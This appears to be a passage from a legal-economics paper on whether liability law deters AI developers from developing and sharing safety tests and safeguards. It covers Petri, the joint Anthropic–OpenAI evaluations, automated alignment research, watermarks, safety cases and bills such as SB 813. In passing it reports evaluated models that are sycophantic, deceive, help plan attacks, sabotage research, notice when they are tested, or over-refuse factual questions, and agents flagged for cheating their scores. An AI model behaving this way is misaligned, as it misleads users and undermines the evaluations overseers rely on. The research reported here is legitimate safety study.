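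The defence depends on whether the defect could be discovered, not on whether it could be corrected. A published evaluation that reveals a new danger can therefore deprive every developer of the defence, including the one that published it, whereas a published alignment technique affects the defence only if it also makes the danger easier to detect. If a developer keeps the evaluation secret, its rivals may still be able to argue that nobody could have found the problem. The developer's own position would be weaker if the evaluation came to light, which the Directive makes more likely by allowing courts to order a defendant to disclose relevant evidence once a claimant has presented a plausible case. If the defendant refuses, the court must presume that the product was defective unless the defendant can prove otherwise.

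## What AI developers publish, share and withhold

Anthropic and OpenAI have published both tests and safeguards. The Raines' lawsuit against OpenAI cites test results that the company published itself. If fear of liability determined what developers publish, they would withhold such tests, along with any safeguard a court might require once it was published. Developers do withhold some things, but the reasons they give are mostly not legal ones.

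### Tests and filters that anyone can use

In October 2025 Anthropic released Petri, free software for testing how language models behave. An "auditor" model plays a user in a simulated situation, and a "judge" model scores the conversation for faults such as deception or sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) added 70 scenarios and made it harder for a model to detect that it was being tested. Anthropic has used Petri on every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the UK's AI Security Institute uses it to test whether models tend to sabotage AI research.

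Anthropic then gave up control of Petri. Mitchell (2026) reported in May, in *Anthropic hands Petri AI test tool to Meridian Labs*, that a non-profit now develops it. Anthropic said this would make people more likely to see the results as neutral. That should also make the results more persuasive in court, and an injured person's expert could run Petri on Claude as easily as on a competitor's model.

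Giving away an unpatented precaution is hard to explain with the argument in Section 3, and Anthropic came close to doing this when it shared Petri. It earns no royalty from the tool. It had already paid to build Petri, so sharing it cost little, and competitors that adopt it have to pay for any repairs they find they need. But sharing Petri also made it easier to prove faults in Anthropic's own products, which a company mainly worried about lawsuits would have avoided.

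Several developers also give away safeguard models, which read a message and judge whether it breaks a set of rules. Meta released Llama Guard in 2023, Google released ShieldGemma in 2024 and OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard in 2025. In section 7's example, a careful developer preferred to wait for someone else to build a shared monitoring tool. These companies didn't wait, perhaps because they needed filters for their own products anyway. All three distribute models for other businesses to run, and those businesses are more likely to choose a model that comes with a filter.

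### Two competitors test each other's models

In June and early July 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI ran their internal alignment tests on each other's public models. Each company relaxed some of the filters around its models so that the other could test the models rather than the filters. They published their results on the same day in August.

*Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) describes Anthropic's half of the exercise. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, which reason at length before answering, behaved as well as or better than Anthropic's own models. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing to help simulated users with plainly harmful requests, such as planning attacks on sporting events. All the models except o3 struggled with sycophancy to some degree. Some even encouraged simulated users who seemed delusional, most often GPT-4.1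 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.

In the other half, OpenAI (2025) found that Claude models were good at following a developer's instructions when a user tried to override them, but worse than o3 and o4-mini at resisting attempts to bypass their safety training. On a test of factual accuracy, they refused to answer up to 70% of the questions.

Some of what OpenAI and Anthropic published could help plaintiffs. Someone suing over sycophancy in GPT-4o could argue that OpenAI already had a safer alternative in o3. OpenAI could answer that o3 took longer to reply, and that Anthropic had tested the models without the extra instructions and filters in ChatGPT. Even so, both companies had published specific faults in products they were selling, or had been selling until recently. OpenAI also wrote that laboratories should "hold each other accountable and raise the bar for standards". A lawyer worried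 about the standard of care would probably have advised against including that statement.

The exercise may have harmed the companies less than it seems. OpenAI had launched GPT-5 earlier in August and could present the older models' faults as problems it was already fixing. Each company saw the other's results before publication. Neither claimed to make precise comparisons, and Bowman and colleagues warned that the absolute scores from their automated audits had no meaning.

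### A cheap way to fix known faults

Petri finds faults but does not correct them. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) tested whether AI agents could develop the corrections. The study covered ten faults that researchers already know how to measure, including deception, sycophancy and leaking private information. For each fault, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 spent up to 48 hours reading earlier research, proposing training methods and trying them on a small open model. Each method had about 30 minutes of training on one processor. The agents could not copy answers from a stronger model, and a method failed if it significantly damaged the small model's mathematics, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions.

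For all ten faults, the top-scoring method also improved the model's results on a test that the agents had never seen. The selected methods also worked on models between 1.8 and 4.7 times as large. In separate week-long runs, agents reduced all ten faults together in larger models, including one with 72 billion parameters.

These results weaken the defendants' argument from section 7 that a technique proved on one model may not work on another. Chen and colleagues also estimate that each agent costs about $4 an hour to run, so five agents working for 48 hours would cost at most $960 per fault, not counting the processors used for training. A developer could not plausibly call this precaution too expensive, so it would have to argue that the method did not work on its own model or made the model less useful.

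For comparison, 28 experienced safety researchers proposed 30 methods for seven of the faults, with up to eight hours for each. The best automated method beat the best human proposal on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison was hardly fair. The agents could revise their methods after seeing the results, while the people had one attempt. The winning automated method was also the best of about 150, so luck probably raised its score.

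Chen and colleagues also tried the approach on a commercial model. Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours designing training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. After training on about 2,400 examples, the early version scored 65% on alignment, against 72% for the version Anthropic released. Sonnet 5 had been trying to raise this score, so 65% probably overstates how well aligned the model was. The score also covers only the ten faults, and the agents cannot work on a fault that nobody knows how to measure.

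The study's code and benchmarks are public. If its results hold for commercial products, it is a clear case of a developer's staff publishing work that could raise the standard of care for the developer and its competitors. Anthropic may still benefit, because the study advertises what Claude can do and anyone who repeats it with the same agents has to pay for Claude.

### OpenAI's watermark and other things held back

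Bowman and colleagues acknowledge that companies publish a significant share of their work on alignment tests only after long delays, or not at all. They regret this because it prevents researchers from learning from one another, but they don't explain why companies do this.

AI developers share some information with competitors but not with the public. In March 2025 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, announced that its members had agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. A private warning lets a competitor repair a weakness before attackers learn of it. It also keeps plaintiffs from learning of the weakness, at least until one of them demands the messages in a lawsuit. The messages would then show what each member knew and when. Developers might therefore share privately because they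 fear misuse, liability or both.

OpenAI's text watermark is the best-known safety tool that an AI developer built but did not release. It slightly changes how a model chooses words, leaving a pattern that readers don't notice but that software designed to look for it can recognise. In August 2024 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that the tool had been ready for about a year and was 99.9% effective on long enough passages. In an OpenAI survey, nearly 30% of ChatGPT users had said they would use it less if it added watermarks and a competitor did not.

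OpenAI's public explanation was that people could easily remove the watermark by translating the text or having another model reword it. It also worried that the watermark could stigmatise people who use ChatGPT because English is not their first language. The survey suggests that OpenAI also had a commercial reason not to go first, because it could lose customers. The table-saw manufacturers in section 5 had a similar reason to hold back, but the risk they faced was losing lawsuits.

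Liability explains little here, because a teacher who unknowingly marks a chatbot's essay has no obvious negligence claim against the chatbot's developer. Releasing the watermark was therefore unlikely to create an expensive duty. Google also made the opposite choice under much the same law. In October 2024 its AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, released a text watermark, SynthID Text, as free software. It had tested the watermark on about 20 million responses from Google's Gemini chatbot and found that users rated marked and unmarked answers about equally.

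Google DeepMind has reportedly become more reluctant to publish other research. The *Financial Times* reported in April 2025, based largely on interviews with current and former staff, that the laboratory had tightened its review process and imposed a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI. Researchers said the laboratory was unwilling to release work that competitors could exploit or that made Gemini look worse than other models. One said the laboratory had blocked a paper on weaknesses in ChatGPT because publishing it might look like retaliation. A person close to the laboratory denied that it blocks papers on security weaknesses.

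The reported motives are competition and reputation. But a paper showing that Gemini was less safe than its competitors could hurt Google in court as well as in the press, and staff who knew only that a manager had refused permission might not know which risk worried the manager more.

### Companies that ask for stricter standards

In July 2026 OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking abilities. OpenAI then tightened its controls and paused some training. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI's new monitoring adds an estimated 20% to the computing needed to run the models it covers. OpenAI said that higher security standards had been very costly and had greatly delayed its research.

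OpenAI asked for more on 28 September. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. Ideally the documentation would amount to a safety case, which is a structured, evidence-based argument about a system's risks. Aviation and nuclear power already use safety cases. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) said the company had introduced safety cases and that its requirements were slowing its releases.

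The September statement could hurt OpenAI in court. If the company continued a training run without the documentation and the resulting model injured someone, the victim could quote OpenAI's own opinion that this should not be allowed. OpenAI did qualify the statement by calling full safety cases an "aspirational north star". A lawyer might have suggested that wording, but so might an engineer who doubted that anyone could yet write a rigorous safety case for an AI model.

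OpenAI made the statement when it was already paying for many of the precautions. A developer in that position gains if its competitors have to pay too, which is the motive of raising rivals' costs from section 3. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* comes close to stating this motive. It describes the company's September pause as having "a real competitive cost" and calls for shared standards so that cautious developers are not at a disadvantage. A company that cared only about safety could make the same request, because its precautions do less good if its customers switch to careless competitors.

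In November OpenAI also published internal figures on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, and proposed that developers use it to agree limits on how capable their models become. Jakub Pachocki, its chief scientist, conceded that the figures give competitors "a clearer picture of where we stand", according to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026), but he thought the need for shared safety measures was more urgent. Perplexity is a measure of capability, not a precaution, so releasing the figures does little to raise the standard of care directly. But the release suggests that a developer will sometimes give up a commercial secret to influence common rules.

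In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published a plan to "pace the frontier". The company's main commitment was to accept embedded evaluators, outside experts who assess a developer's work from inside the company. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised to match this commitment. The commentator thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, interprets Anthropic's later prospectus for investors to mean that it will carry out the rest of the plan only if the whole industry does.

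Embedded evaluators could make it harder to hide a precaution. In section 4's example, a firm could save money by keeping a $1 million precaution secret and unused if a plaintiff had less than a one-in-three chance of finding out and winning $3 million. Suppose evaluators raised that chance from 20% to 50%. The firm's expected damages would rise from $0.6 million to $1.5 million, which is more than the precaution costs, so the firm would save money by using it. The effect would be smaller if the evaluators had to keep their findings confidential, but a developer with many unused safeguards would still have good reason not to invite them.

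thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* reports that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to create a standards body by early 2027. If they do, courts would probably give its standards more weight than one company's blog post. The three companies would also influence how demanding the standards were, and could push for weaker ones as well as stricter ones.

Developers publish some documents in response to new laws. OpenAI (2026) released a governance framework in May to explain how its practices fit the new requirements in California and the EU. Such a document is poor evidence of what a developer would share voluntarily.

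### Evidence of legal advice

The public accounts of the decisions above include no legal advice against publishing a safeguard. Such advice is usually confidential, so its absence is weak evidence that none exists.

Anthropic warned investors in its prospectus that people could sue it over harm caused by its models, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. But companies selling shares have to list their risks, and a general warning does not show that lawsuits affect what Anthropic publishes. Investors can also sue over a misleading prospectus, so liability encourages a company to disclose dangers in it.

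The closest thing to direct evidence concerns social media. In October 2025 a judge in Washington, D.C., ruled that Meta could not use lawyer–client confidentiality to withhold certain documents about its research on harm to teenagers. She found that Meta's lawyers had advised researchers to block or limit parts of their findings to reduce the company's liability. Meta said the discussions were routine and nobody had deleted any research. Meta also develops AI models, so the ruling shows that at least one AI developer has received roughly this kind of advice. But the research was about a product's dangers, so the ruling supports Ramakrishnan's worry about investigating risks more than the standard-raising effect.

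### Five explanations compared

Fear of liability is one of at least five competing explanations for what developers publish. The table shows what we would expect to see if each were true.

| Explanation | What developers would withhold | What developers would share | How it fits the cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liability | Additional precautions, and tests that reveal dangers | Little that a plaintiff could use | Poorly for Petri, the joint tests and the work of Chen and colleagues |
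| Competition | Methods that improve products or reveal capabilities | Safety work with little commercial value | Well for the reported embargo at Google DeepMind, poorly for OpenAI's perplexity figures |
| Misuse | Details of attacks and dangerous capabilities | Filters and repairs | Well for private warnings through the Frontier Model Forum |
| Reputation and recruitment | Unflattering results | Impressive research by named authors | Well for the reported reluctance to criticise Gemini, less well for the joint tests |
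| Influence over regulation | Evidence for rules the developer dislikes | Tests and procedures that a regulator could adopt | Well for safety cases and perplexity |

Worries about liability and competition would lead developers to withhold different kinds of safety research. If research only makes a legally required precaution cheaper, a developer worried about the standard of care could publish it safely, while one worried about competition would keep it secret. If research produces an additional precaution with no commercial value, the developer worried about the standard of care would withhold it, while the one worried about competition could publish it. Anthropic has published both kinds of research, including a much cheaper version of its constitutional classifiers, so neither motive can always determine what it publishes.

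Recruitment may be a bigger reason for publishing than the companies' statements suggest. Both Petri and the study by Chen and colleagues came out of the Anthropic Fellows Program, which supports people doing safety research. Researchers build their careers on published work, so a programme that kept all its results secret would presumably attract fewer of them. Recruitment would explain why Anthropic publishes papers better than why it keeps developing a free tool for others to use.

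Concern for reputation can also lead a company to help its competitors. Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* quotes Anthropic's warning that a serious incident involving any developer's model could cause "broad reputational damage to the AI industry". On this view, Anthropic benefits whenever a competitor uses Petri to find a fault before the public does. The benefit is largest when this prevents a rare disaster that would make the news everywhere, and small for the everyday faults that Petri also detects.

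The table leaves out two simpler explanations. People at these companies may want to prevent harm regardless of how it affects the business. Researchers also have a scientific reason to keep some tests secret, because a developer can train a model to pass a test without making it behave better elsewhere. A developer that withholds its best evaluation may therefore be trying to keep the evaluation useful rather than to protect itself. Chen and colleagues hid one test for each fault from their agents to avoid this problem.

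Fear of misuse is the hardest motive to separate from fear of liability. A description of how to get round a model's safeguards helps attackers and also shows a court that the developer knew about the weakness, so either concern would lead a developer to keep it private. Once the developer had repaired the weakness in every model still in use, publication would help attackers very little, but people injured before the repair could still use it as evidence. Silence at that stage would give some support to the liability explanation, unless competitors' models still had the same weakness.

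### Why published work is a biased sample

Suppose a developer finishes 100 safety studies, half of them favourable to its models. It publishes 80% of the favourable studies and 20% of the others. Outsiders see 50 papers, 40 of them favourable, and may conclude that the models are much safer than they are. They would see the same mix of papers from a developer with safer models that finished only 50 studies and published them all.

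In *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024), Oscar Delaney, Oliver Guest and Zoe Williams found 80 papers on safe AI development that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI had published between January 2022 and July 2024. They sorted the papers by subject, which shows where the companies' published work is concentrated. They noted that companies may have good reasons not to publish some research, such as keeping it from attackers. A count of published papers is not enough to test the withholding claim, because a researcher would also need to know how many studies each company had finished and whether the share it published fell when it faced more lawsuits.

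The record probably overstates how much developers share. Companies announce the tools they give away, but the safeguards they drop are hard to find, like the abandoned precautions in section 5. The watermark became well known because people gave details to a newspaper. Most of the examples also come from Anthropic and OpenAI, which publish a lot about safety, and outsiders have almost nothing to study when a developer doesn't publish.

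The timing of publication can also bias the public record. By the time Anthropic and OpenAI published their joint tests, GPT-5 was already available. If developers usually wait to publish until they have an improved model, the record will contain mostly faults they could fix. The faults they could not fix may be more dangerous, and a plaintiff would struggle to name a precaution against them.

Chen and colleagues required each agent to write a short paper describing a method before testing it, and the agent could not change the paper after seeing the result. The researchers could therefore account for all 1,601 methods, including 39 that they flagged for cheating. An AI developer could register its safety studies in the same way, have an embedded evaluator check the list, and publish only how many it had started, finished and released. Outsiders could then calculate what share of the work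 they were seeing, and the developer would not have to reveal any dangerous details.

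## Legal rules meant to reward developing and sharing precautions

Under negligence law, a careful firm invests too little in better precautions because other people bear the harm that those precautions would prevent. Lawmakers could make the firm pay for that harm, pay the firm for its research, or protect it when it shares what it has learned. These remedies can conflict. For example, protecting firms that share a precaution can weaken their reason to use it.

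### Charging manufacturers when nobody was negligent

Strict liability most directly addresses the claim that firms develop too few precautions, because a strictly liable firm gains from the $1 million precaution in section 1. But if manufacturers paid for every accident, the people who operate their machines would have less reason to be careful.

In *Liability for robots II*, Guerra, Parisi and Pi (2021) propose a compromise for accidents caused by a robot's decisions, such as a surgical robot cutting out healthy tissue. Under "manufacturer residual liability", a negligent operator or victim bears the loss, and the manufacturer bears it if neither was negligent.

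They doubt that negligence law can make manufacturers do enough research, because courts have no direct information about how far the technology should have advanced. A court can tell whether a surgeon ignored the robot's warnings, but it would struggle to tell whether another year of research would have improved the robot's decisions.

In their model, expected losses are inversely proportional to the manufacturer's investment, r. Suppose that careful use of the robots would still cause expected losses of 100/r, with both amounts in millions of dollars. The manufacturer then minimises

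r + 100/r

by investing $10 million and expecting to pay $10 million in damages. That is also the cheapest combination for society. If it invested only $5 million, it would expect to pay $20 million in damages, so its total cost would rise to $25 million. Without residual liability, it would invest no more than it needed to sell the robots.

This works even if buyers do not understand safety, because manufacturers of dangerous robots have to charge more to cover their expected damages. Residual liability also encourages the use of known precautions. Guerra and colleagues expect manufacturers to replace or improve old robots through free software updates, maintenance plans, or leases instead of sales.

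The main drawback in their model is that careful operators use robots too much, because somebody else pays for the accidents. A manufacturer can correct this by charging for each use, as many AI developers already do. Potential victims who don't deal with the manufacturer or the operator would still have no reason to limit their own exposure.

The proposal fits AI developers imperfectly. It covers only robots over which a human operator has at least some control. The manufacturer pays nothing if it proves that the operator was negligent. Guerra and colleagues welcome this because it gives manufacturers a reason to record how people use their robots. But it also gives manufacturers a reason to write terms of use that ordinary people often break. OpenAI has already cited its terms of use in its defence against the Raines.

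The support for residual liability is theoretical. Galasso and Luo's study of damages caps is consistent with the idea that liability creates demand for safer technology, but their study of implants suggests that it might also drive suppliers away. DuPont left the implant market after winning every case, and a supplier that expected to lose cases despite taking care would have even more reason to leave.

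### When a developer cannot pay

Strict liability loses much of its effect when a disaster would cost more than the firm owns. Suppose an AI developer has $50 billion and a 0.02% chance each year of causing a $1 trillion disaster. A precaution that halves the chance prevents $100 million of expected harm a year but saves the developer only $5 million in expected payments. If the precaution costs $8 million a year, a strictly liable developer will not use it.

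Negligence does better here, because a developer that omitted a required precaution would expect to pay $10 million a year and so would spend the $8 million. But if the precaution cost $20 million, the developer would ignore the standard too, even though society would still gain five times that amount from the precaution. Neither rule would give the developer a reason to invent the precaution, since under strict liability using it would cost more than it saved, and under negligence it would add to the cost of being careful.

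Compulsory insurance could encourage both the development and the sharing of precautions. If the developer had to carry $200 billion of cover, installing the precaution would cut a fair premium from $40 million to $20 million, so the developer would be willing to pay $8 million for it. This depends on the insurer recognising that the precaution works, which is hard when the disaster has never happened. An insurer that covered several developers would also have a reason to share one developer's discovery with the others.

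Weil has proposed elsewhere that courts award punitive damages for smaller accidents that reveal a risk of an uninsurable disaster. A developer would then pay for part of that risk while it could still afford to. The proposal cannot help if no smaller accident comes before the disaster.

### Subsidies and double negligence

Strict liability doesn't reward a firm for research that helps its rivals, even if the firm can pay for all the harm it causes, so Endres and colleagues add a research subsidy. In section 3's scrubber illustration, a subsidy covering one third of research costs would bring strictly liable firms up to the ideal level of technology. If the firms' research costs differed, the firm with cheaper research should get the larger subsidy, because its rival would have worse technology and so would benefit more from each leaked improvement.

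A government that knew each firm's research costs could reach the ideal result under either strict liability or a well-chosen negligence standard. Endres and colleagues find that a government that does not know these costs and has to offer every firm the same subsidy can reach the ideal result only under double negligence, which covers technology as well as emissions, and even then not always.

The rule can work because a firm's choice whether to comply reveals something about its research costs. A firm with cheap research may find it worthwhile to meet both requirements, while a firm with expensive research may prefer to miss one and pay for the harm it causes. The government therefore doesn't have to ask firms about their costs, which they would have reason to exaggerate.

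Double negligence and subsidies address the claim about development, but they require a government to have a lot of information. The model assumes that the government knows how much harm the pollution does, how much research leaks to other firms, and everything else relevant except the firms' research costs. The government also has to measure technology. An AI rule could require a monitoring system that catches a given share of dangerous requests, but somebody would have to choose which requests to test it on. A minimum research budget would be easier to check, but a developer could meet it with useless research.

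These subsidies do not reward a firm for sharing more than would leak anyway, because the model treats the amount of research that reaches rivals as fixed. A government could pay for publication separately. If courts expected only publicly known precautions, section 3's innovator would publish the $1 million precaution in return for a prize slightly above $1 million a year. A patent can sometimes provide the reward without public money.

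### Standards that depend on the technology adopted

A research subsidy does not get firms to use a precaution that already exists. *Innovative Negligence Rules* (Dari-Mattiacci and Franzoni, 2014) examines this problem when courts cannot verify what it costs to adopt a new technology. Such courts cannot simply declare a firm negligent for failing to adopt, because they do not know whether adoption was worthwhile.

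They recommend setting a standard of care for each technology that differs from the level that would otherwise be best for it. Whether the standard should be higher or lower depends on whether the new technology reduces or increases expected harm. To encourage firms to adopt a safer technology, the law could require slightly less care than would otherwise be best from firms that adopt it, or slightly more from firms that do not. Either change gives firms a reason to switch, but some firms then take too much or too little care for the technology they use.

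The 2013 working version of *Innovative Negligence Rules* also recommends strict liability when the injurer could adopt a technology that reduces harm, and negligence when the victim could adopt one. It recommends that a negligence standard depend mainly on the safety a firm achieves rather than on what the firm spends.

In Section 1's example, the price of a precaution fell from $1.5 million to $0.5 million. If the law requires a firm to spend $1.5 million a year on care, the firm saves nothing by finding the cheaper method, but if the law requires it to keep the probability of an accident at 1%, it saves $1 million a year. Likewise, a rule requiring AI developers to devote 20% of their computing to filters would have removed most of Anthropic's financial reason for reducing its classifiers' computing overhead to about 1%.

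Courts would still have to keep an outcome standard fixed, because if they demanded a lower probability of an accident whenever research made one affordable, the standard-raising effect would return. When accidents are rare, courts would also struggle to tell whether a developer meets the standard. A developer with a 0.1% yearly chance of causing a disaster will probably go decades without one, and so will a developer with half that chance. Courts would have to rely on test results, and a developer can train its model to pass a known test.

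### Confidential reports and cyber warnings

Two American statutes try to reduce the legal risk for firms that share information. The Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005 covers hospitals, doctors and other health care providers that report errors and near misses to a patient safety organisation, which collects reports from several providers and looks for ways to prevent harm. Patients who sue generally cannot obtain these reports or use them in court, but they can still obtain medical records and documents that exist separately from the reporting system.

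In 2019 the health department's inspector general found that more than half of American general hospitals worked with a patient safety organisation, and that nearly all of those found it valuable. This suggests confidentiality attracts participants, but the hospitals' opinions are weak evidence that fewer patients were hurt.

The Act also leaves much of the standard-raising effect in place. A hospital's report about a better checklist stays confidential, but if other hospitals start using the checklist, patients can cite that practice.

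Confidentiality can also discourage a firm from using what it knows, because it makes a secret, unused precaution harder for plaintiffs to find. Embedded evaluators might have the opposite effect (section 8). Protecting only the report, and not the firm's other records, limits this problem.

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 goes further in protecting sharing. It bars lawsuits against companies for exchanging defensive measures or signs of cyberattacks in the way the Act prescribes, and exempts those exchanges from antitrust law. A defensive measure can be a technique for stopping an attack, so the Act covers precautions as well as dangers. The Act does not itself create a duty to act on a warning, but it doesn't protect a company from every claim that it carelessly ignored one.

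The protections are temporary. Congress has extended the Act until 11 December 2026, and the House has passed a renewal through 2035 as part of its defence bill (MeriTalk, *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension*). Banks and utilities are among the industries asking Congress for the longer extension (DiMolfetta, *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*, 2026). Senator Rand Paul insists that any long-term renewal include a provision about speech (Roll Call, *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate*, 2026).

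The industry coalition told Congress that the speed of sharing depends on the Act's legal certainty. The coalition's members benefit from the legal protection, so their support is not independent evidence that it works. The Department of Homeland Security's inspector general reported in 2024 that the volume of warnings shared through the government's automated system fell by more than 90% between 2020 and 2022, although the protection had not changed. Legal protection may be necessary for some companies to share warnings, but it does not guarantee that they will.

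The Act would probably cover an AI developer's method of stopping hackers from stealing a model. It would not cover a training method that makes a chatbot less likely to encourage self-harm, because that method does not defend a computer system against an attack. The House bill would add a definition of AI and deal with AI tools used strictly for cybersecurity, but it would still leave out most alignment techniques.

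### Antitrust limits on joint safety work

Competitors who work together on safety also have to consider antitrust law, which forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain competition. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act reduces the risk for joint research. It requires courts to weigh a venture's effects on competition instead of condemning it automatically. Members who notify the government in time can also limit damages to a successful plaintiff's actual losses, instead of the usual three times those losses, though they owe the plaintiff's legal costs in either case.

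The Act addresses development and sharing, but it can also protect firms suspected of avoiding adoption, as the table-saw case shows. The government issued its December 2003 notice about the manufacturers' joint venture under the Act, and that notice helped end SawStop's lawsuit. A court may struggle to tell a venture that is trying to build a better brake from one that gives its members an excuse to wait. The Act generally does not protect agreements that stop members from doing other research. This limit is useful because, in Puller's model, independent research makes collective restraint harder.

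Antitrust law gives developers little reason to keep a safety test such as Petri private, because sharing it with competitors hardly restrains competition. An agreement among competitors to delay models or limit their capabilities is much riskier legally, because it restricts what customers can buy. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the Supreme Court refused to let engineers justify a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that competition would make buildings less safe. AI developers who privately agreed to slow down therefore could not count on good intentions as a defense.

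Congress could exempt such agreements, but a broad exemption for "safety cooperation" might also cover the all-or-none agreement that SawStop alleged. An exemption for exchanging tests and safeguards would carry less risk if each developer remained free to use them whenever it liked.

### The RISE Act

Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced the Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise Act, or RISE Act, in June 2025. The bill would protect AI developers from many civil suits when a professional, such as a doctor or lawyer, uses an AI product to serve a client. To qualify, a developer would have to publish information about the model's testing and limitations and the instructions that govern its behaviour, and keep it all up to date. The protection would not cover reckless or deliberate misconduct.

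The bill would reward disclosure, so it addresses the claim about sharing. But it mainly covers information that helps professionals judge when to trust a product. A developer could qualify for the bill's protection without adopting a better safeguard or explaining to competitors how to build one. The protection would also weaken the developer's reason to do research, because the developer would no longer pay for some of the harm its product caused.

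This is almost the reverse of residual liability. If neither the developer nor the professional had to pay, the client would bear the loss. Guerra and colleagues argue that manufacturers can pass the cost of accidents on to operators through prices, but operators have no comparable way to make manufacturers do more research. A large hospital system might persuade its supplier to make safer software, but a small law firm probably could not.

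### What remains of SB 813

California's SB 813 also began as a liability shield. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis, *SB 813* (2025), the original bill would have let private organisations chosen by the state attorney general certify AI products. Certification would have been a defence to claims for injury or property damage unless the defendant intended the harm.

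The committee objected that this set a ceiling on safety. A certified developer would have little financial reason to look for new risks or go beyond the requirements, so it might adopt a "check-the-box" approach. Businesses that used certified products would also have a reason not to investigate dangers, in case their knowledge made later harm look intentional. The committee also worried that certifiers would compete for customers by lowering their standards. The bill's sponsor, Fathom, hoped to become a certifier.

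Supporters replied that independent experts could revise safety requirements faster than traditional agencies. The bill also let the attorney general remove a certifier whose methods had become obsolete. But the attorney general could not alter a certifier's plan, and a certification would have protected everyone who used the product.

The bill's author agreed to replace the defence with a presumption that the developer had taken due care, which a plaintiff could overcome with contrary evidence. Legislators later removed the presumption too, as the official summaries of successive versions reproduced in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) show. A further version, described in the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026), would have required a commission to write both minimum and "advanced" safety standards and review them at least once a year.

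| Version of SB 813 | What certification or an audit would do in a lawsuit |
|---|---|
| March 2025 | Defeat the claim unless the harm was intentional |
| Amendment agreed in April 2025 | Make the court presume due care unless the evidence showed otherwise |
| June 2026 | Provide no stated protection |
| Law signed in September 2026 | Count as relevant evidence without deciding the case |

The final text of the law, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives developers neither immunity nor a presumption of due care, and it does not require anyone to have an audit before developing or selling an AI system. The state's Government Operations Agency has until 1 January 2028 to create criteria for approving independent organisations that assess AI risks. The Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney's *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks* describes the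 framework as voluntary.

A developer audited under a standard identified through the law can use the audit as evidence of care. But the law does not make audit reports confidential in lawsuits, so an injured person could presumably use any faults the auditor found. A developer that fears creating such evidence still has a reason to avoid an audit.

The law may encourage sharing more than development. The agency must convene working groups that include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies, and report the groups' findings to the legislature. It must also revise its criteria to reflect new technology and emerging best practices. One developer's better evaluation could therefore influence how auditors assess other developers, although failing to follow a standard under the law does not by itself make anyone liable. The final text drops the separate advanced standards and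 a process that would have let independent experts propose them.

### Would a safe harbour freeze the standard?

A safe harbour fully or partly protects a firm from liability if the firm meets stated conditions. If those conditions stay the same, the firm keeps what it saves by finding cheaper ways to meet them. But it has no legal reason to exceed them, like the polluter in section 2 whose standard was fixed too low. If a certifier raised its requirements after every discovery, the standard-raising effect would return.

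A careful firm also gains less from a safe harbour than it might seem, because it would otherwise pay damages only when courts make mistakes. If section 1's firm received complete immunity for adopting the $1 million precaution, it would pay only $1 million a year. It would then gain from adopting the precaution if it had expected to pay for more than a third of the original $3 million in harm, rather than more than half. But people injured by the firm's other mistakes would lose their claims.

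Lawmakers could instead promise that, for five years after a precaution is published, no firm would be found negligent for failing to use it. At a discount rate of 10%, a permanent cost of $1 million a year has a present value of $10 million, or about $6.2 million if it starts five years later. The delay reduces the cost of a discovery to a careful firm but never makes the discovery profitable. During the delay, victims lose $2 million in protection each year for every firm that waits.

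A schedule of increasingly strict requirements would give firms more reason to innovate, provided the regulator announced it in advance and kept to it. A developer that had to reach a certain level of safety by a certain date would gain from any cheaper way to reach it. But the regulator would have to predict what research could achieve, and a schedule based on the cost of Anthropic's first classifiers could easily have been too lenient.
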